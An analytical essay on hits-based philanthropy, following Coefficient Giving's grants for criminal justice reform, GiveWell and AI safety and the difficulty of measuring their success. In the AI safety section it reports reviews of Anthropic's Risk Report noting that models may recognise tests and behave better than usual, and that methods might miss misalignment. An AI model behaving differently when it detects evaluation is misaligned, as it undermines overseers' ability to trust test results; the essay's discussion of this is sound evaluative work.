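A funder that expects nine in ten projects to fail can explain away almost any run of failures. If it makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until the funder has made 29 grants, and by then it may have spent a decade on the wrong projects.

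The organisation, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, now asks for more than the essay did. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* has a rule against funding projects when staff aren't sure what success would look like. Staff also forecast each grant's odds of success and track those forecasts. If projects given a 30% chance succeed 5% of the time, the funder can find out long before it has a hit. This is a good reply to the objection, provided that the forecasts cover the goals that matter and someone neutral grades them.

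Some risky projects are easy to measure once they have succeeded. Coefficient Giving has funded campaigns since 2016 to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and it counts these campaigns among its hits. No trial could have predicted their success, but campaigners can check whether the more than 2,700 companies that made commitments keep them. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of such campaigners, found that companies had fulfilled 92% of the commitments due by 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

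Coefficient Giving also reports disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology for fighting malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic funding that its grantees campaigned for after COVID-19 never arrived. It gives no totals for hits and failures, so outsiders cannot work out how often its bets succeed.

Failure in these examples means wasted money, but Kokotajlo and Oprea object in *Counterproductive Altruism* that it can be much worse. Effective altruists often say that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for believing this are also reasons to think that the most harmful projects do orders of magnitude more harm than the merely useless ones. For example, a funder who backs the wrong team for an important job may crowd out a better team, and the loss is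 then as large as the success would have been.

If Karnofsky's risky grant also had a 2% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 400. With a 10% chance, it would fall to zero. An investor in a company can lose only the stake, so venture capital is no guide to handling the risk of doing harm. Karnofsky had noted that he chose his historical examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

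He would reply that the funder still checks the worst plausible cases. This check works for dangers that staff can foresee, such as a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against a reform. It works less well for crowding out, because nobody sees the better team that never formed. But the objection doesn't always favour measured programmes, since Clough's worry about bed nets and political pressure is also about an unnoticed harm.

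### Criminal justice reform as a test

One of Open Philanthropy's first programmes tried to reduce the number of people in American prisons and jails without increasing crime. The programme followed the essay's model closely. In 2015 the organisation hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the work, and described its entry into the field as largely a "bet on Chloe". When it announced the end of the programme in 2021, it reported grants of more than $130 million over six years and promised about $50 million more to help Cockburn's team start an independent fund, Just Impact.

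From early on, the programme had a numerical test for grants. Staff valued a year of prison averted at $50,000 and a year of jail averted at $100,000, and wanted at least $100 of value for each dollar spent. They could therefore pay up to $500 for each year of prison averted, minus discounts for the chance that the reform would fail or would have happened anyway. They used the test only where they thought it feasible.

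The hundredfold standard came from cash transfers. Open Philanthropy judged that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to a very poor person as to someone in a rich country, and its *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains that the organisation first used the return on such transfers as the minimum for its own grants. In 2019 it concluded that GiveWell's charities could use much more money at a return of about 1,000 times. By that standard, the $1 million grant would have had to avert 20,000 years of imprisonment. Cockburn said in 2020 that the programme's estimated return was about 250 times, which met the original standard but not the new one, though she thought this figure left out a lot.

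Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, thinks the funder should have seen this sooner. Sempere built a rough model in which spending $2 billion to $20 billion had a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25% to 75%, 5 to 50 years earlier than otherwise. The results are in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

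| Use of the money | Estimated cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation | $245 |
| Cash transfers from GiveDirectly | $690 |
| Closing Rikers, a notorious New York jail | $837 |
| Reform of the whole prison system | $8,160 |

Sempere's model makes system-wide reform about 33 times as expensive as bed nets, but the figure is fragile. Sempere first published an average of $76,000 per QALY, then corrected it after readers objected to the method. The original calculation averaged the cost per QALY across simulated futures, so a few futures in which reform achieved almost nothing raised the average enormously. Dividing the average cost by the average benefit gives $8,160 per QALY. The model also ignores crimes by people released early and the money saved on prisons. But Sempere considers its assumptions optimistic, and the funder's own estimate also suggested that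 reform was less cost-effective than bed nets.

Sempere also objects that about half of the roughly $200 million went to the programme after the 2019 rethink. Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the yearly budget stayed at about $25 million from 2017 to 2021, and that the jump in 2019 came from recording multi-year grants all at once. They added that a sudden exit would have made future grantees and staff afraid to rely on the organisation. These are reasonable answers to the suspicion that spending surged late, but they are a weaker defence of the $50 million parting grant, which funded work that Open Philanthropy had already judged less cost-effective than the alternatives.

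Relying on a specialist may have slowed the decision. As Sempere points out, people who work inside a field have little incentive to look for evidence that something else should replace it. Staff did make forecasts, but most concerned single grants rather than whether the programme should exist, and the officers running each programme graded them. Sempere suggests paying outsiders to argue against a programme's rationale, or letting them bet against it.

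The episode is an example of a hits-based funder changing its mind even though no study had found that the reforms failed. Open Philanthropy praised the team for notable wins and for attracting other donors, but dropped the programme because bed nets looked like a better use of the money. If GiveWell had found fewer good uses for money, Open Philanthropy might have continued the work with no more certainty about its effects.

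### Estimates in place of measurements

Coefficient Giving doesn't require measured impact before it makes a grant, but it has continued to estimate impact in numbers. For its work on global health and wellbeing, it divides each grant's estimated value by the grant's cost and compares the result with a minimum return. If a grant might lead to more housing or faster scientific progress, staff estimate how that would affect people's health or incomes. The organisation sets aside separate shares of money for farm animals and for risks to the far future, including those from AI, rather than putting them on the same scale.

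Estimates of the value of speculative grants depend heavily on who makes them. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did, but rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. In a similar exercise in 2022, the ratio for Coefficient Giving's grants was only 1.27, although the researchers and grants were different.

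Much of the disagreement is about assumptions that no trial can settle, such as how often policy campaigns succeed and how long their effects last. GiveWell's researchers are more sceptical about both. In the shrinkage formula, this means starting with a lower typical value for policy work or pulling estimates more strongly towards it. Coefficient Giving responded by giving equal weight to both teams' views, which made GiveWell's grants look better. It also admits that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. It therefore takes uncertainty into account, but a threefold gap between two careful teams is large enough to reverse many funding decisions.

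### The billion-dollar gift to GiveWell

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $400 million of its grants that year went to global health and wellbeing. This category includes vaccine research, housing campaigns and farm animal welfare, so it doesn't separate proven work from speculative work. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving that year.

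In July 2026 the funder raised the amount to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell granted $418 million in all of 2025. If the December forecast implied total giving of about $1.6 billion, and nothing else had changed, the extra $825 million would bring GiveWell's share to roughly 40%. The true share will probably be lower because the funder is also expanding its other programmes.

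Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a "one-off surge". The funder expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and wants to fill gaps now and help charities grow before that money arrives. The funder concedes that the money may never come, because much of it depends on very volatile assets.

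With more to spend, the funder also accepted lower returns. Its minimum for grants in global health and wellbeing has moved a good deal over the years:

| Date | Minimum return |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | about 100 times |
| 2019 | about 1,000 times |
| 2023 | about 2,100 times |
| December 2025 | about 2,000 times |
| July 2026 | about 1,000 times |

Coefficient Giving's current minimum requires a dollar to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health grant can meet this by saving a year of healthy life for $100. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its own minimum from 8 to 6 on a separate scale, on which Coefficient Giving's new minimum is about 4.5. By these estimates, the weakest grants GiveWell would make were still better than the weakest Coefficient Giving would make itself. Moving money to GiveWell until their weakest grants are equally good does more good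 overall, and Coefficient Giving gives this as its most important reason for the gift.

Open Philanthropy also had practical reasons for giving through GiveWell. Health programmes can expand faster than advocacy or research, giving through GiveWell takes little staff time, and GiveWell's work provides better feedback about what is working. A funder can consider these advantages without measurability bias, as long as it doesn't count any of them twice.

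The funder is still making speculative bets. In September 2026 it offered to help start or expand funds that each tackle one neglected problem in global health and wellbeing, with $10 million to $50 million or more for those ready to operate at scale. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a single manager for each fund, who can spend the budget at their discretion. This resembles the model Karnofsky proposed in 2016, but the manager is accountable for solving the problem as well as for making good grants.

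## Funding AI safety research without a measure of success

Coefficient Giving's most speculative grants are in AI safety, which aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Hen welfare campaigners can at least check which companies keep their promises, but a funder of AI safety is trying to make something that has never happened less likely, and can't observe what would have happened without its grants.

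Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder's grants cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. That would be an enormous achievement, but hardly anyone could tell, because the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 91% if the grants worked and 90% if they did nothing. Someone who was 50% confident that the grants worked should be 50.3% confident after seeing no catastrophe. A trial would need about 13,500 worlds in each group to detect the difference reliably.

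Researchers can study the risk indirectly by testing AI models for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, which means pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. These tests don't settle how large the risk is. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the AI company Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The *Risk Report* itself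 lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. But more access does not necessarily settle such questions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If experts with this much access can't be sure how high the risk is, a donor can hardly tell how far a grant has lowered it.

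### More than a billion dollars a year

Donors have put a lot of money into AI safety anyway. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. An outside estimate for 2025 is higher, at about $400 million, but it adds up public grants in two of the funder's funds, which may cover a wider range of work. The other main philanthropic funders gave perhaps $150 million between them in 2025, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money. 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

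Effective altruists do not fund only what they can measure. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about as much as it has promised GiveWell for the year since raising that allocation from $175 million to $1 billion in July. In 2025 its AI safety commitments already equalled about four-fifths of all the money GiveWell directed. Gobry's description of a movement that mostly buys bed nets is out of date.

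However, most of this money comes from one couple, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary donors do. A funder can also give generously to a field whose results nobody can measure and still favour the projects in that field with the most countable output.

### What grantmakers go by

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and wants more rigorous grounds for confidence than current methods provide. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Neither condition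 depends on whether the research makes AI safer.

A decision made this quickly has to rest largely on judgements about people and plans. The forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes some of the questions involved, such as how competent the applicant is and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, cited a student's perfect grades at Stanford and six graduate-level courses among its reasons for a $40,680 grant for the student's master's degree.

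Grantmakers also encourage people to propose new projects. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, the grantmaker Jake Mendel describes spending most of the working week trying to get better proposals, for instance by pitching research ideas to promising people. Mendel also calls the team's strategy for technical grants "currently underdeveloped". Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants, so a few people's views have a large effect on the field.

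Funders mostly report results using proxy measures, countable things that stand in for the outcome that matters. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* mentions that MATS, a training programme it supports, trains more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that MATS supplies the field with staff, but there is no similar evidence that more staff make a catastrophe less likely.

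A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested scoring projects in "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million cuts in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative best guesses. The unit still helps to show what the case for AI safety depends on. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion of bed nets would save 200,000 people. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, $1 billion of AI safety work would save as many in expectation by averting 25 micro-dooms. Anyone who puts the risk at several per cent may find a cut of that size easy to believe, but no observation could distinguish it from no effect, or from a small increase in the risk.

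### A 53-fold return

One attempt to value an AI safety grant borrows its method from venture capital. Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to grant as they see fit, was an early supporter of Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution. Manifund (2026) then calculated what its support would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up:

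- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund.
- Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant: 0.2 × $160 million = $32 million.
- The return for the early donors is $32 million ÷ $599,700, or about 53-fold.
- Manifund's stake would have grown to 53 × $143,000, or about $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all such grants.

The 20% is a guess, which Manifund considers conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team seems to come from Timaeus. Counting only the base of $108 million lowers the return to 36-fold and the stake to $5.15 million, just short of what Manifund had spent. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself each year, but ignores how later sales would dilute the early donors' share. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the next three years, the early donors would have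 kept about half of their original share, and the return would be 27-fold.

The main problem is that the calculation measures how strongly a later funder agreed with earlier ones, since the whole $32 million is money that Coefficient Giving decided to spend. Better assumptions would not fix this. The return would still be 53-fold if Resolution's research turned out to be useless, whereas a start-up's losses would eventually reveal such a mistake. The return also rises when funders have more to give, and Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to grow about sixfold from 2024 to 2026.

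Agreement from a well-informed funder is still some evidence that a project is good, and the founder of Timaeus says Manifund's money let the group start months earlier. A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that when a large funder backs a project, it should repay the small funder who backed it first. This would be risky because it would give small funders a reason to guess what Coefficient Giving will like, when they may be most useful for backing projects it overlooks.

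Some of the other successes that Manifund (2026) lists in an appeal to donors rest on a better proxy. Manifund gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. Researchers who adopt a tool learn whether it works, which a second funder usually doesn't, but they may still not learn whether it makes AI safer.

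### The streetlight inside the field

Some AI safety researchers argue that their own field favours what is easy to measure. They say research with clear metrics draws money and people away from harder conceptual problems, such as how to check the aims of a system that is smarter than its overseers.

An outside analyst estimated that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding in 2024, or about $19 million of $28 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The analyst spent a few hours on the funder's public database that autumn and sorted most of the grants by name alone. Funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

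An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the $28 million was an underestimate, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet in the database. Many of the evaluation grants had also come from a single call for proposals on that subject. The funder's own total for 2024, which includes security and field-building, is $168 million. The $19 million for evaluations is about 11% of that, although some of the rest may have paid for evaluations too. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said it had too few people to assess grants and had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The 68% share is therefore weak evidence that the funder preferred evaluations because their results were easy to measure.

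Funding has also changed since then. An Open Philanthropy list of grants from early 2025 shows four for benchmarks and for tracking AI's biological capabilities, totalling about $0.8 million, roughly half of what Timaeus received in the same list. The Resolution grant is nearly six times the analyst's whole $28 million, and much of Resolution's work is theoretical. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, has raised a £27 million fund for alignment research with its partners and chosen the first 60 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the same fund and mentions support for "conceptual approaches". Measurement work has also received large grants, including $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It is unclear what share of funding evaluations get now, but theoretical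 work now has a large funder.

More money may not be enough if the problem lies in how researchers choose their work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when its sensors are unreliable. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that he is making progress on something, but very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

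This could distort a field even if every decision in it were sensible. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of those on hard problems give up, compared with a tenth of those on easy problems. After three years, about 85% of the people left would be working on easy problems.

Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems and find excuses afterwards, and he wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. He accepts that, on his model, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. He thinks they mostly aren't, but he takes this as given and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He explains how a field could drift towards easy work but doesn't show that AI safety has done so.

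A later reviewer of the post answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". A young field has to find out which of its ideas are wrong, and experiments on existing models can show this quickly. Easier problems also train researchers and produce tools for the harder ones. METR's October review supports this reply, because it judged the risk low mainly on the basis of the models' limited capabilities, and many evaluations measure capabilities. But the review also partly supports Wentworth, because the available methods could not confidently rule out misalignment, and the argument from limited capabilities will weaken as models improve.

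Some critics accept that researchers who start with easy problems would eventually solve the central ones, and object only that this would take too long. On this view, how much testable work the field should do depends partly on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

Resolution argues that theoretical research has more sources of "ground truth" than research that tries to raise a score, and rejects the idea that theory is the hardest kind of research to evaluate. Mathematicians can check a proof, for example. But a correct proof about a simplified model of an AI system may not apply to a real one, so theorists can also be tempted to work on whatever is easiest to check.

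### Too little measurement

Jason Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders measure too little. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that stopped work in 2025 after several of these funders declined to fund it, so he has a stake in the argument. Before running the group, he spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored each application against written criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

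Green-Lowe looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants for a mainstream foundation. He considers this insularity especially harmful in AI safety. A malaria funder with poor methods can improve by watching malaria rates, but an AI safety funder gets little such feedback and so needs other people's experience more. When Open Philanthropy rejected his group, it expressed doubts about the group's political aptitude but gave no scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund does score applications, from −5 to +5, but Green-Lowe objects that this only turns an overall impression into a number. He suspects that grantmakers with research backgrounds favour research over advocacy because it is familiar to them.

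One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets invite abuse. If funders scored advocates on meetings with congressional officials, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe would also score the quality of the meetings and let funders overrule the total if they explained why. Written criteria would make decisions easier to compare and criticise, which matters when one organisation supplies most of the money. But he also wants to award some points for countable results, such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. Counting apartments provided to homeless people measures something they need, but nobody knows how much another paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Giving these counts much weight would introduce the measurability bias that critics see in GiveWell.

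Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It wants to move faster because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, in which case money that arrives after a long review may be too late to help.
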